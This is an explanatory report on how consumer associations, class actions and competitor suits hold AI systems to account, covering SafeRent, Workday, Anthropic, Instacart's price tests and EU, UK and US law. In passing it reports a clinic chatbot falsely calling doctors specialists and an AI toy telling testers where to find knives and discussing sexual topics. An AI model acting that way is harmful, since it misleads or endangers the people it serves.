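# Collective litigation as oversight of AI: consumer associations, competitors and class actions

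## What is collective litigation, and who brings it over AI?

Collective litigation means court cases that a few members of a group, or an outside organisation, bring for the benefit of the whole group. In May 2026 a German court ruled for a consumer association that had sued a beauty clinic whose chatbot wrongly called its two managing doctors specialists. CMS noted in *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) that the ruling was still open to appeal in June. Other claimants have sued over software that scores tenants or sorts job applications, books that developers copied to train chatbots, and a phone maker's advertising of its AI features.

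A patient had little reason to bring the clinic case alone. Someone who books a treatment because of a false title may be satisfied with it, or may have a claim worth less than a lawyer would charge for a first letter, and may never learn that the title was false. The European Commission's *Representative Actions Directive*, an official guide to the EU law on such cases, explains that people hold back because they are unsure of their rights and the procedure, are reluctant to go to court, and would probably spend more than they stand to gain.

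Apple's Siri case puts numbers on this. In May 2026 the company agreed to pay $250 million to settle claims that it had advertised AI features for its voice assistant that it could not yet deliver, with $25 to $95 for each buyer, according to the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities* (2026). Nobody hires a lawyer over $95. But the proposed deal covers roughly 36 million devices, as IBTimes UK (2026) reported, and across that many buyers a trivial loss becomes a very large one. (Spread over every device, the money comes to about $7 each. The advertised range works only if most buyers never file a claim.)

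AI makes this pattern more common because a company can apply one model to everybody it deals with. Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that may face such claims, points out that a single flaw can then affect a huge group, and that any one decision is hard to explain. The difficulty of explaining a decision matters even when the individual loss is large. A job applicant rejected by screening software has lost something worth suing over, but can't tell from one rejection whether the cause was age bias or stronger competing applicants. Finding out requires comparing many applicants, which a single applicant has no way to do.

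### The basic terms

In a class action, one or a few affected people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the AI company Anthropic in 2024 for training its Claude chatbot on pirated books. The resulting settlement covers more than 482,000 books, most by people who never met the three authors or their lawyers.

In a representative action, an organisation that is not itself a victim sues to protect consumers, who are not claimants but can benefit from the result. For example, a German consumer association persuaded a Cologne court that the AI chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat unlawfully used minors' data for advertising, according to *Urteil* ("Judgment"), a notice from vzbv, the national federation of such associations. EU law calls an organisation that a member state has approved to bring these actions a "qualified entity".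 English courts use "representative action" to mean a case in which one party sues for others who have the same interest in the claim.

In a competitor suit, a business sues a rival for unfair or misleading conduct. The law firm Härting explains that the German court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct and as a breach of competition law. A rival clinic with genuine specialists on its staff would therefore clearly have had a grievance of its own.

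Every kind of claimant needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular case. A renter rejected by a scoring algorithm has standing, but a journalist who merely suspects that the algorithm is biased generally does not, however good the evidence is.

Anyone who sues for a class in the United States must obtain certification, a judge's decision that the case may go ahead for the group. In a case over a tenant-screening score, the judge would ask whether the rejected renters have enough in common for one case to resolve all their claims. Several European systems have a similar step, called the admissibility stage.

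Collective cases also differ in whom the result binds. Under an opt-in rule, it binds only people who join the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* describes an American example in which Derek Mobley, who says Workday's hiring software discriminated against older applicants, won permission to notify others so they could opt in. Under an opt-out rule, the result binds everyone in the group who does not leave, as it did in the Anthropic settlement. EU member states may choose either rule, or a mixture, for claims for money.

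The two main remedies courts can give a successful group are an injunction and redress. An injunction is an order to stop or change a practice. Snap could have to pay up to €250,000 for each breach of the Cologne court's order over Snapchat's chatbot, according to Rijo's *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* (2026). Redress repairs harm already done, through compensation, refunds, repairs or other remedies. In the Anthropic case, it is about $3,000 per book, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books by the time a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Under the EU directive, an injunction automatically benefits all the consumers concerned, whereas who benefits from redress depends on the opt-in or opt-out rule.

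In disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery, each side in a lawsuit gives evidence to the other under court rules. This may be the most valuable thing a lawsuit offers in AI cases, because it lets a claimant's lawyers ask a scoring company for the documents that explain its score, which the public can't do.

### Three kinds of claimant

The table gives the usual position. Details vary by country and by statute.

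| | Consumer association | Affected people (class action) | Business rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for | Consumers in general, or a defined group of them | Themselves and everyone in the same position | Itself; customers benefit only indirectly |
| Must show | That the law entitles it to sue, and that the company broke a rule protecting consumers; no loss of its own | That the company's unlawful conduct harmed them, and that the group's claims are alike enough to decide together | That the rival acted unfairly or misled customers, and that this harmed or threatened its own business |
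| Can win | An injunction; in many systems also redress for the consumers it represents | Money for the group, and often a change of practice | An injunction, and damages for its own losses |
| Moves it to sue | Its mission, and complaints from the public | Compensation; for the lawyers, a fee | Lost sales, or the fear of them |

The last row matters because none of these claimants has a duty to examine AI systems in general, and each sues only when its own reason is strong enough. A harm that costs rivals nothing, gives lawyers no prospect of a fee and draws no complaints to a consumer association can continue for years without anyone suing.

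### Public officials who also sue

A regulator is a public authority that supervises and enforces rules. It can usually open an inquiry on its own initiative, before anyone has proved a loss. In the EU, the distinction between public and private claimants is blurred because a qualified entity may itself be a public body.

State attorneys general in the United States are public officials, though they are easy to confuse with private claimants because they do much of their work by suing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a week in October 2026 when both sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On the Tuesday, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over how the company had acquired children's data. On the Wednesday, eight attorneys general sued it, mainly for claiming without foundation that its products were safe. Their complaints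 also mentioned children's data, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The family must persuade a judge to certify a class before it can represent any other child. The attorneys general do not need certification, because their office entitles them to enforce state law, but each represents only one state. The eight shared lawyers and used long identical passages but filed separately. Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts are now set to consider many of the same claims. Four private individuals also sued OpenAI that Wednesday through the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law. California has grouped many of that organisation's earlier cases into one coordinated proceeding. This saves effort, but the cases are still not a class action, because each person sues over their own injury.

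Public bodies sometimes support private claimants without suing. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal regulator of job discrimination, backed Mobley when Workday asked the court to dismiss his case. The commission relied on its own guidance about hiring algorithms, which later disappeared from its website. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using the theory of disparate impact, under which a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful because it produces much worse outcomes for a protected group. The order governs enforcement by federal agencies, and Mobley's case continued without them. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that had allowed the disparate-impact claims over age to proceed, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records. Private claimants have the advantage of not depending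 on a government's priorities, at least where the statute lets them sue.

### One case from rejection to settlement

Oversight of an AI system consists of finding a harm, proving it, stopping it, and deterring other companies from causing similar harm. A lawsuit may accomplish some of these tasks but not others. The class action against SafeRent Solutions, an American company that scores rental applicants for landlords, is a useful example because its court record is unusually full.

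Fortune (2024) reported that in spring 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman hoping to rent a flat in Massachusetts, received an email saying that a "third-party service" had denied her the tenancy.

On 25 May 2022, Louis and Monica Douglas, both Black women with federally funded housing vouchers, and a local non-profit sued SafeRent and a property manager that used its scores. SafeRent's score ran from 200 to 800 and relied heavily on credit history and eviction data, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, a case summary with the court docket. The score did not account for vouchers, which on average pay more than 73% of the rent directly to the landlord, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, by class counsel Cohen Milstein. The claimants argued that the scoring had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic voucher holders.

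A complaint is normally public, so this was the first time outsiders could learn of the alleged problem. But the complaint contained only allegations, and the statistics behind them were indirect. The lawyers cited an Urban Institute study of credit scores in general, which found medians of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. They inferred that a score built on credit history would show a similar gap, which is a sensible inference from outside but not a test of SafeRent's algorithm.

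SafeRent then asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the ban on disparate impact in housing did not extend to screening companies. The Justice Department and the federal housing department filed a statement of interest in January 2023, and a trade association for the consumer data industry filed a brief the next month. On 26 July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the housing discrimination claims proceed and dismissed a claim under the state's consumer protection law. A judge at this stage takes the claimants' factual allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling did not establish how the score behaved. Its value to the public was as a published legal decision, available to other screening companies, that a firm may have to answer for housing discrimination even if it is not a landlord.

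The two sides decided to try to settle before starting full discovery, which they expected to be long and costly. In October 2023 the judge issued an order protecting confidential material, and SafeRent handed over documents that only the lawyers could see, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024). The documents covered the two women's applications, how SafeRent's three scoring models worked and how it calculated the score. Researchers and other tenants would have wanted this material, but it stayed confidential.

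A mediation session on 6 November 2023 produced an outline agreement, and the parties signed a memorandum of settlement on 22 December. If the talks had failed, the case would have gone on to full discovery, a dispute over class certification, expert reports and perhaps a trial, which usually makes evidence public and ends in a judgment. The judge gave preliminary approval in April 2024. Class members were then notified and given a chance to opt out, and none objected. Final approval came on 20 November 2024, two and a half years after the complaint.

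Under the terms, which are public, SafeRent agreed to pay $1.175 million into a fund for the class and up to $1.1 million for the lawyers' fees and costs. For five years it will not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless the National Fair Housing Alliance, or a similar body that both sides accept, has validated the score for such applicants. Landlords who use its other models must certify that an applicant has no voucher before they receive a score. These terms are close to what the claimants had asked for, and they stopped the practice the claimants complained of.

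No court has decided whether SafeRent's scores discriminated. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) certifies the class only for settlement and bars anyone from using the settlement against SafeRent as evidence that the allegations were true. The company still maintains that its scores comply with the law. A settlement can leave less unresolved. In the Anthropic case, a judge had already ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that the company had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites, and that finding was public before any money was paid.

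The Massachusetts court keeps authority over the SafeRent agreement for five years after the company confirms its changes, so the claimants can return to court if SafeRent breaks the agreement. The effect on other companies is harder to judge. Cohen Milstein, the firm that won the settlement, calls the terms a baseline that screening companies nationwide should follow, but it has an interest in praising them. The agreement binds only SafeRent and protects voucher holders in Massachusetts. Competitors elsewhere can read the terms, but they cannot see the documents that would show whether their own scores have the same fault.

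## Which laws let groups sue over AI, and whom do they leave out?

Mary Louis could sue SafeRent on behalf of other renters because the US Fair Housing Act lets renters sue over discrimination without waiting for an official to act, and federal court rules let one renter sue for many others. A group always needs both a duty that private claimants can enforce and a procedure for enforcing it together, but many people harmed by AI systems have only one.

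### What the EU directive allows

The Representative Actions Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), requires every member state to offer at least one procedure in which a qualified entity can seek both injunctions and redress. It covers only breaches of the EU laws listed in its first annex, and only breaches by a "trader", meaning a person or body acting for business purposes. It protects only consumers, defined as individuals acting outside their "trade, business, craft or profession".

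Under Article 4, an organisation that wants to bring cases in other member states must be a solvent non-profit that has worked publicly for consumers for at least twelve months. It must also be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the case and publish its sources of funding. Courts in other member states must accept its place on the official list as proof of standing, though they may check that its purpose fits the case. For domestic cases, each state sets its own criteria and may approve an organisation for a single case. The cross-border rules favour existing organisations. If tenants rejected by a scoring company form a new association, it can't sue in another member state until it has done twelve months of public work for consumers.

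In some countries the approved organisations are mostly privacy groups. Matheson's *The Representative Actions Directive and the rise of artificial intelligence* lists three in Ireland, all known for work on civil liberties or digital rights. One of them won permission in May 2025 to bring the first Irish case, over online advertising. Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026) reports that five of the nine in the Netherlands deal only with privacy. More groups there could therefore sue over an AI system that misuses data than over one that misprices insurance.

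Under Article 8, the organisation can seek an injunction without finding a consumer who wants its help, or proving that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. A state may require it to ask the company to stop first, but it can sue if the practice continues for two weeks after that. In an AI case, the organisation must prove that a practice broke the rules, but not what the model did to any particular person.

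Compensation is harder to obtain. Under Article 9 the organisation can seek it without waiting for an official finding against the company. Each state can choose opt-in or opt-out for its own residents, but consumers who live elsewhere must always opt in to a case under the directive. If the same faulty chatbot misleads customers in 27 countries, an opt-out case in one of them automatically covers only that country's residents.

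By September 2026 every member state except Spain had written the directive into national law, according to *From Collective Harm to Redress* (2026), a newsletter from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations. Spain is more than three and a half years late. Its parliament has postponed the deadline for amendments to the bill 53 times, apparently because the parties disagree about opt-out cases and outside funding. Spanish consumer associations can already bring collective cases under the country's civil procedure code, according to The Global Legal Post, but in the Commission's view Spain still lacks, among other things, rules for qualified entities to sue across borders. The Commission sent Spain a formal warning in April 2026 and can now ask the EU's Court of Justice to impose financial penalties.

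The finished national laws also differ considerably. BEUC counts eleven states with a separate admissibility stage and eleven without one. In the Netherlands, that stage has taken an average of 554 days in the court of first instance. A company may replace the disputed model more than once in that time.

### Which AI duties a group can enforce now

Article 110 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds the Act to the directive's annex, so that qualified entities can bring representative actions over breaches of it. The Act doesn't create a separate right for groups to sue. Article 110 has applied since 27 July 2026, a date set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

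The same regulation postponed many of the duties that claimants would most like to enforce. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the regulation did not change the original bans or the duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, with the main dates in one place.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
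|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026; developers of older content generators had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
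| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules will require developers to examine their training data for bias, keep records and provide for human oversight. EU legislators delayed them on the reasonable ground that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. Until the rules apply, a consumer association that sues over a biased credit score has to build its case on data protection, equality or consumer law.

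The gap will not close completely in December 2027 either. Under the European Union's amended text, high-risk systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could install a scoring model in November 2027 and keep using it unchanged without ever having to meet the high-risk rules. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

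Among the duties already in force, the new ban on intimate images looks like a promising basis for an injunction. It covers image generators built to make such pictures, and general ones that foreseeably produce them because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. An association would not have to prove that the provider intended this. The provider's best defence may be that the people pictured never used its service, so a directive for consumers does not protect them. No court seems to have settled this yet.

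### Personal data and the missing mandate

Article 80 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains a separate rule for groups. It protects "data subjects", people who can be identified from information that someone holds about them, whether or not they are consumers. They can give a non-profit body a mandate, which is an instruction to complain or sue for them and, where national law permits, to claim compensation. Article 80(2) also lets member states allow such bodies to act without a mandate, but it does not list compensation among the available remedies.

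In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (case C-319/20), the German consumer federation vzbv challenged how Facebook obtained people's consent for games in its App Centre to use their data. No user had asked the federation to sue. The Court of Justice ruled in April 2022 that the GDPR allows national law to permit such a case. The federation did not have to name anyone whose rights Facebook had infringed, as long as the practice could affect the rights of identifiable people.

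That ruling settled injunctions but not damages. A court in Rotterdam, hearing a damages claim against Amazon, has since asked whether an organisation can claim compensation for people who never instructed it. Its questions, set out in the European Union's *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland* (2025), include whether it matters that Dutch law gives people two chances to opt out. Houthoff still described the issue as open in August 2026. If a mandate is required, opt-out damages claims for breaches of the GDPR will no longer be possible anywhere in the EU.

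### People whom a model puts into a group

Nikiforov argues on the blog Transformative Private Law that these laws overlook groups that AI systems create by sorting people under labels such as "likely defaulters" or "susceptible users". Such a group may not exist outside the model, its membership can change, and its members usually don't know they belong to it. The AI Act repeatedly refers to risks to "groups of persons", but people seeking compensation must sue as consumers or identifiable data subjects. Nikiforov worries that some of the people harmed will be neither, and names workers, students and welfare recipients as people whom the directive does not fit.

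An employer's software might reject a job applicant because it predicts that she will leave within a year. She is probably not a consumer, since looking for paid work is hard to describe as acting outside one's profession, so the directive would not cover her. She is certainly identifiable, because the employer has her name, her CV and a score attached to both. She can therefore give a non-profit a mandate under Article 80, and in some countries an organisation could seek an injunction without one. The main obstacle is that she won't think of giving a mandate unless she suspects that something went wrong.

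She may also have a route outside the three laws Nikiforov compares. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a lawyer who had said on the radio that he would not hire gay people (C-507/18). It held that member states may let an association sue over discrimination in employment, and claim damages, even when there is no identifiable victim. Neither the directive nor the GDPR offers this option, which is available only where national law provides for it.

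The directive offers less help to a welfare claimant whose payments stop after a model flags her for fraud. She isn't acting as a customer, and the benefits office isn't a trader, because the definition includes publicly owned bodies only when they act for business purposes. The GDPR does cover her, because the office knows whose payments it stopped. National law may also help. In 2020 a coalition of Dutch civil society groups persuaded a court in The Hague that the legislation behind SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life.

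Both examples fall outside EU consumer law, as Nikiforov says, but data protection law covers them. A hypothetical case outside both areas of law is an employer that stops advertising jobs in a district because a model built on anonymised records rates the area as a poor source of staff. The residents never applied, so no file contains their names, and they aren't consumers. This gap is real but looks narrower than the argument suggests. It is also partly a gap in legal duties, since a better procedure for group lawsuits would not help the residents if the employer had broken no rule.

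Nikiforov's argument is strongest on compensation, which goes only to people who can be found and can show that the unlawful use of their data harmed them.

### How much support an opt-out case needs in the Netherlands

Dutch law comes closest in the EU to the American class action. Since January 2020, a statute called the WAMCA has let organisations claim damages for everyone in a group who does not opt out. Before then, they could usually obtain only a declaration that the defendant had acted unlawfully. CMS describes the Netherlands as a preferred forum for collective cases, many of them privacy claims against large technology companies.

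The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, used the statute against the software companies Oracle and Salesforce. It accused them of using cookies to build profiles of ten million Dutch internet users for advertisers, and demanded at least €500 for each user. (Houthoff puts the total at €10 billion, half from each company; other summaries of the case give €5 billion.)

Hardly any of the ten million had heard of the foundation. It cited likes on its website and endorsements from other organisations as evidence of support. The Amsterdam District Court found this inadequate and dismissed the case, but the Court of Appeal let it continue. In its appeal, Salesforce (2024) said that the foundation had been set up for this one claim, that a commercial funder would take 10 to 25% of the proceeds, and that an aggressive advertising campaign had accompanied the likes.

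On 17 July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court overturned the appeal ruling. The lower judges had accepted support from a "not insignificant" number of people as enough. La Gro's *WAMCA Supreme Court ruling* (2026) explains that they should have asked whether a sufficiently large proportion of the whole group supported the case. The endorsements could count, but the judges should not have relied on anonymous likes without checking that these came from people in the group. The Hague Court of Appeal will now decide the matter afresh, based on how much support the foundation has when that court rules, so the foundation can still gather more.

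The WAMCA, the Dutch class action law, sets no percentage for how much of the affected group must support an organisation. Wijn & Stael's *De Hoge Raad verduidelijkt bepaalde aspecten van ontvankelijkheid onder de WAMCA* (2026), a commentary in Dutch and English, concludes that the level of support required is still unsettled. The Dutch Supreme Court did allow for an organisation with relatively few supporters, provided they are a balanced reflection of the whole group.

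There is good reason for the stricter test, because the result will bind millions of people who do nothing, and a foundation that nobody has chosen could settle their claims cheaply. But the test is hard to meet for groups that a model has created. People who don't know that a model has labelled them can't support a case about it, and it is hard to assemble a balanced sample when only the company knows who else is in the group. Nikiforov had proposed accepting anonymous likes as proof of support, citing the appeal ruling that the Supreme Court has now overturned.

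### Why English claims fail the "same interest" test

An English representative action lets someone sue on behalf of people who share the "same interest" without requiring them to sign up. Claimants have found it almost unusable against technology companies, although in theory it suits claims about an AI model that treats millions of people alike.

Richard Lloyd, a former director of the consumer organisation Which?, sued Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing it had allegedly tracked in secret in 2011 and 2012. He sought the same sum for each user, suggesting £750, so that nobody would have to give individual evidence. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected this approach. The data protection law then in force compensated people for financial loss or distress but not for a breach alone, so each user would have to show what they had suffered.

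The judges accepted that the users might share an interest in proving that Google had broken the law. They suggested two stages, in which a court would first rule on the breach for everyone and individuals would then claim their own losses. But the first stage produces no money to pay the lawyers, and the second requires people to come forward one by one. Simmons & Simmons says representative actions are opt-in in practice.

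Andrew Prismall tried to avoid the problem by suing for misuse of private information, a different area of law in which losing control of information can itself justify damages. He sued Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million patients. A London hospital trust had passed their records to DeepMind for an app that detected kidney injury, and in 2017 the data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law. The Court of Appeal rejected the class action in *Prismall v Google* (2024). It reasoned that without evidence about individuals, the claim could rest only on what was true of every patient, including the one with the weakest case. Some records contained little sensitive information, and some patients had made the facts public themselves. Such patients might have no claim at all, so the 1.6 million did not have the same interest.

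In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty, a picture agency, alleged that Stability had trained its image generator on Getty's photographs. One of the claimants also sought to represent some 50,000 contributors, but the High Court refused in January 2025 because the group's members could not be identified at the start. The proposed group consisted of people whose copyright Stability had infringed, and the trial had yet to decide whether it had infringed anyone's. Defining the group as everyone whose pictures Stability had used would have required a record of those pictures. Getty's own claims went to trial without the group.

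These rulings particularly hurt claims about AI. Many AI systems are useful because they treat each person differently, and the more finely a model distinguishes between people, the harder it is to say anything that is true of all of them.

The alternatives are limited. Under a group litigation order, a court manages many claims together, but every claimant has to join. Such cases can still be very large when lawyers see enough money in them. About 1.6 million motorists joined the English claims over diesel emissions. True opt-out cases exist only for breaches of competition law, so a British group can bring one against a technology company for overcharging but not for using a biased model. BEUC reports that in August 2026 the Competition Appeal Tribunal approved a £5 billion opt-out claim against Google on behalf of UK advertisers. In 2021 the government decided against letting organisations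 bring data protection cases without a mandate, as Article 80(2) would have allowed.

### The United States: a strong procedure without a general right to sue

Rule 23 of the federal court rules sets four basic conditions for a class action. The group must be too large for everyone to sue separately, its members must share at least one legal or factual question, the lead claimant's case must be typical of theirs, and the claimant and lawyers must be fit to represent them. If the class wants money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and members must have a chance to opt out. If it wants an injunction, the company must have acted in a way that applies to the class as a whole. Some statutes have their own procedures, which is why older applicants have to opt in to Derek Mobley's age claim against Workday.

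Rule 23 creates no rights, however, so claimants still need a law that private people can enforce. Many successful AI cases have used older laws, such as the Fair Housing Act against SafeRent and copyright law against Anthropic. State legislatures have been less willing to let people sue under their newer AI laws.

| State law | What it covers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Collecting fingerprints or face scans without consent | Anyone affected, for $1,000 or $5,000 in damages |
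| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from 2026 | Discrimination by AI in employment | The state, and workers who have first complained to its agency |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Safety of companion chatbots | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Colorado AI Act (2024, as first passed) | Discrimination by AI in jobs, housing, credit and other fields | The attorney general only |
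| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | Certain intentional misuses, including discrimination | The attorney general only |

The Illinois biometric law helps explain this caution. In 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had violated it 45,600 times by taking drivers' fingerprints, and at $5,000 each the damages came to $228 million. The judge later ordered a new trial on the amount, and the case settled for $75 million. The facial recognition company Clearview AI faced claims under this and other laws and agreed to a nationwide settlement that Matheson puts at $51.75 million. Businesses conclude from such cases that private suits punish them out of all proportion to the harm. Supporters of private suits answer that when only one official can enforce a law, enforcement depends on that official's budget and priorities. Both have a point, and Illinois compromised in 2024 by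 limiting each person to one award rather than one for every scan.

State AI laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and called for a draft federal law to displace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and earlier that year the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. If Congress did displace these laws, private claimants would lose the rights that exist only in them. Federal rights, such as those in housing and copyright law, would survive unless Congress changed them too.

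People whom a system has wrongly labelled may be unable to claim damages in US federal court, even when a law gives them a right to sue. The credit agency TransUnion used software that compared consumers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and it flagged thousands of innocent people. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the 1,853 class members whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages over the false alerts. The other 6,332 could not, because a false label in a company's files had not yet done them concrete harm. This seriously limits the use of damages claims to catch a faulty model early.

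Customers' contracts can also keep them from suing as a group. Many American companies require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one person at a time, and to give up class actions. The Supreme Court upheld such waivers for consumers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) and for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). The waivers don't bind public officials or people who never agreed to them. A chatbot's paying subscribers may therefore find it harder to bring a class action than the authors whose books the developer copied to train it.

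Claimants' lawyers have responded by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once, because the company usually has to pay a fee for each. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with 5,010 couriers, as its own contracts required. This tactic can force a company to pay, but arbitration is private, so claimants in an AI case could all win without the public learning what the system had done.

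## How do claimants find out that an AI system is doing harm?

A patient who asks a clinic's chatbot whether a doctor is a specialist gets a written answer. The patient can check it against a public register and, if it is false, send a screenshot of the answer and the register entry to a consumer association.

A job applicant rejected by screening software has much less evidence. The employer writes that it chose other candidates, but not who they were or whether software made the choice. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. Kim and Eisler's *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* reports that the rejections often came outside business hours, and that one came less than an hour after he applied. Mobley could reasonably suspect that no person had read his applications, but he couldn't tell from the timing how younger applicants had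 fared. Kim and Eisler add that when several programs screen applicants in sequence, applicants often don't know which one rejected them.

### Harms that nobody reports

In *Incognito Consumer Harm*, the legal scholar Yunsieg Kim (2026) uses the title phrase for wrongdoing that companies design so that most victims won't notice it. Kim's examples include a robot vacuum cleaner that secretly films inside people's homes and a dating app that keeps identity documents the company had promised to delete. Enforcement usually starts with a victim, so if no customer notices the filming, nobody complains to a regulator or hires a lawyer. The public learns of it through a leak, a hack or a whistleblower, if at all.

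Kim also concludes that lawyers and legislators mistake the injuries visible enough to litigate for all the harm that occurs. They then propose easier lawsuits, higher damages or bans, all of which work only after somebody has found the harm. Kim wants reform to start with detection. Class actions have the same problem, because at least one person has to know about the harm, even if an opt-out case covers a million people who have no idea that a company wronged them.

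Nobody knows how large this gap is, because undetected harms can't be counted and Kim could cite only examples that came to light. But the argument depends only on the premise that the most visible harms may not be the worst, which is hard to deny. An absurd chatbot answer may attract thousands of screenshots, while a scoring error that deprives people of a home attracts none. Kim's definition covers only deliberate concealment, but a biased hiring model is just as hard to detect if the employer never explains its rejections.

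### Complaints from the public

Complaints are the easiest way to begin to suspect harm. An association that receives forty letters about one chatbot can tell that the problem is not isolated, and law firms look for the same pattern when they advertise for people with similar experiences. Complaints help with harms that customers can recognise and blame on a company, such as a false answer or an unexpected charge.

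Customers will not discover that an AI system is harming them if each assumes that their treatment is normal. LPE Project's *Coalitions of the Scammed* describes how businesses label customers as high or low priority, which affects what they are offered and how staff treat them. A low-priority customer who waits forty minutes on the phone probably assumes that everyone waits that long.

### Test purchases and the Instacart experiment

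Somebody has to compare customers to find such differences. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, had given people a reason to make that comparison. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software lets retailers experiment with prices, and it assured retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests in September 2025, for which the think tank, Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union recruited 437 volunteers. Each test covered one Safeway or Target shop. In four of the tests, the volunteers joined a video call, opened Instacart, selected the same shop and put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets at the same time. They chose collection, or delivery to the shop's own address, so that delivery costs could not affect the result. Then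 they sent in screenshots without buying anything. For the fifth test, volunteers sat together in a conference room in Washington, so their location could not explain the results, which looked the same as in the other four.

Many submissions were incomplete or showed the wrong product, so the researchers analysed only 193. About 74% of the products had more than one price. At one Washington Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where prices varied, the gap between the lowest and highest averaged 13% and was as high as 23%. The total price of a basket varied by about 7%.

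The groups used this to estimate that a family of four could pay an extra $1,200 a year. This is their weakest figure, because a family would lose that much only if it consistently got the highest prices. If Instacart assigned prices at random, weeks with higher and lower prices would largely cancel out.

The experiment was strong evidence that shoppers saw different prices, but it could not show why. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender and income, and in some tests by past use of Instacart, and found no meaningful differences. Instacart said it placed shoppers in test groups at random and used no personal data. The results are consistent with that account but do not prove it, because Instacart has far more data about its customers than the volunteers' survey covered.

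The groups published on 9 December 2025. Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection regulator, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Reuters reported on 17 December that the FTC had opened an investigation. On 22 December, 13 days after publication and without a lawsuit, Instacart ended all tests of item prices. It still lets retailers and brands vary promotions.

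Officials moved more slowly. In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked Instacart about its agreements with 14 retailers and brands. In August the FTC proposed a policy under which a company may break the law if it hides personalised pricing from customers who expect a uniform price (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing*, 2026). In October it ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to explain how they set prices. James (2026) stresses in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the orders are part of a market study and are not a finding that anyone broke the law.

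Chatbots are easier to test, because one person can write questions in advance, put them to the chatbot many times and keep the transcripts. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG reported that an AI teddy bear called Kumma had told its testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual topics. The manufacturer temporarily withdrew the toy from sale. Scripted tests like these can show what a product can say, but they don't measure how often children actually hear it.

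### Audits by journalists and academics

Lindsay Owens, who co-wrote the Instacart report, listed earlier price audits for a US Senate subcommittee in *Your Data, Their Profit* (Owens, 2026). The oldest is from 2012, when the Wall Street Journal found that the retailer Lowe's charged $449 for a refrigerator online in Chicago and Los Angeles and $50 more in other cities. In 2015 the news organisation ProPublica found that The Princeton Review, a test preparation company, charged more in postcodes with large Asian populations. Academics later found higher ride-hailing fares for trips to or from neighbourhoods with more Black residents.

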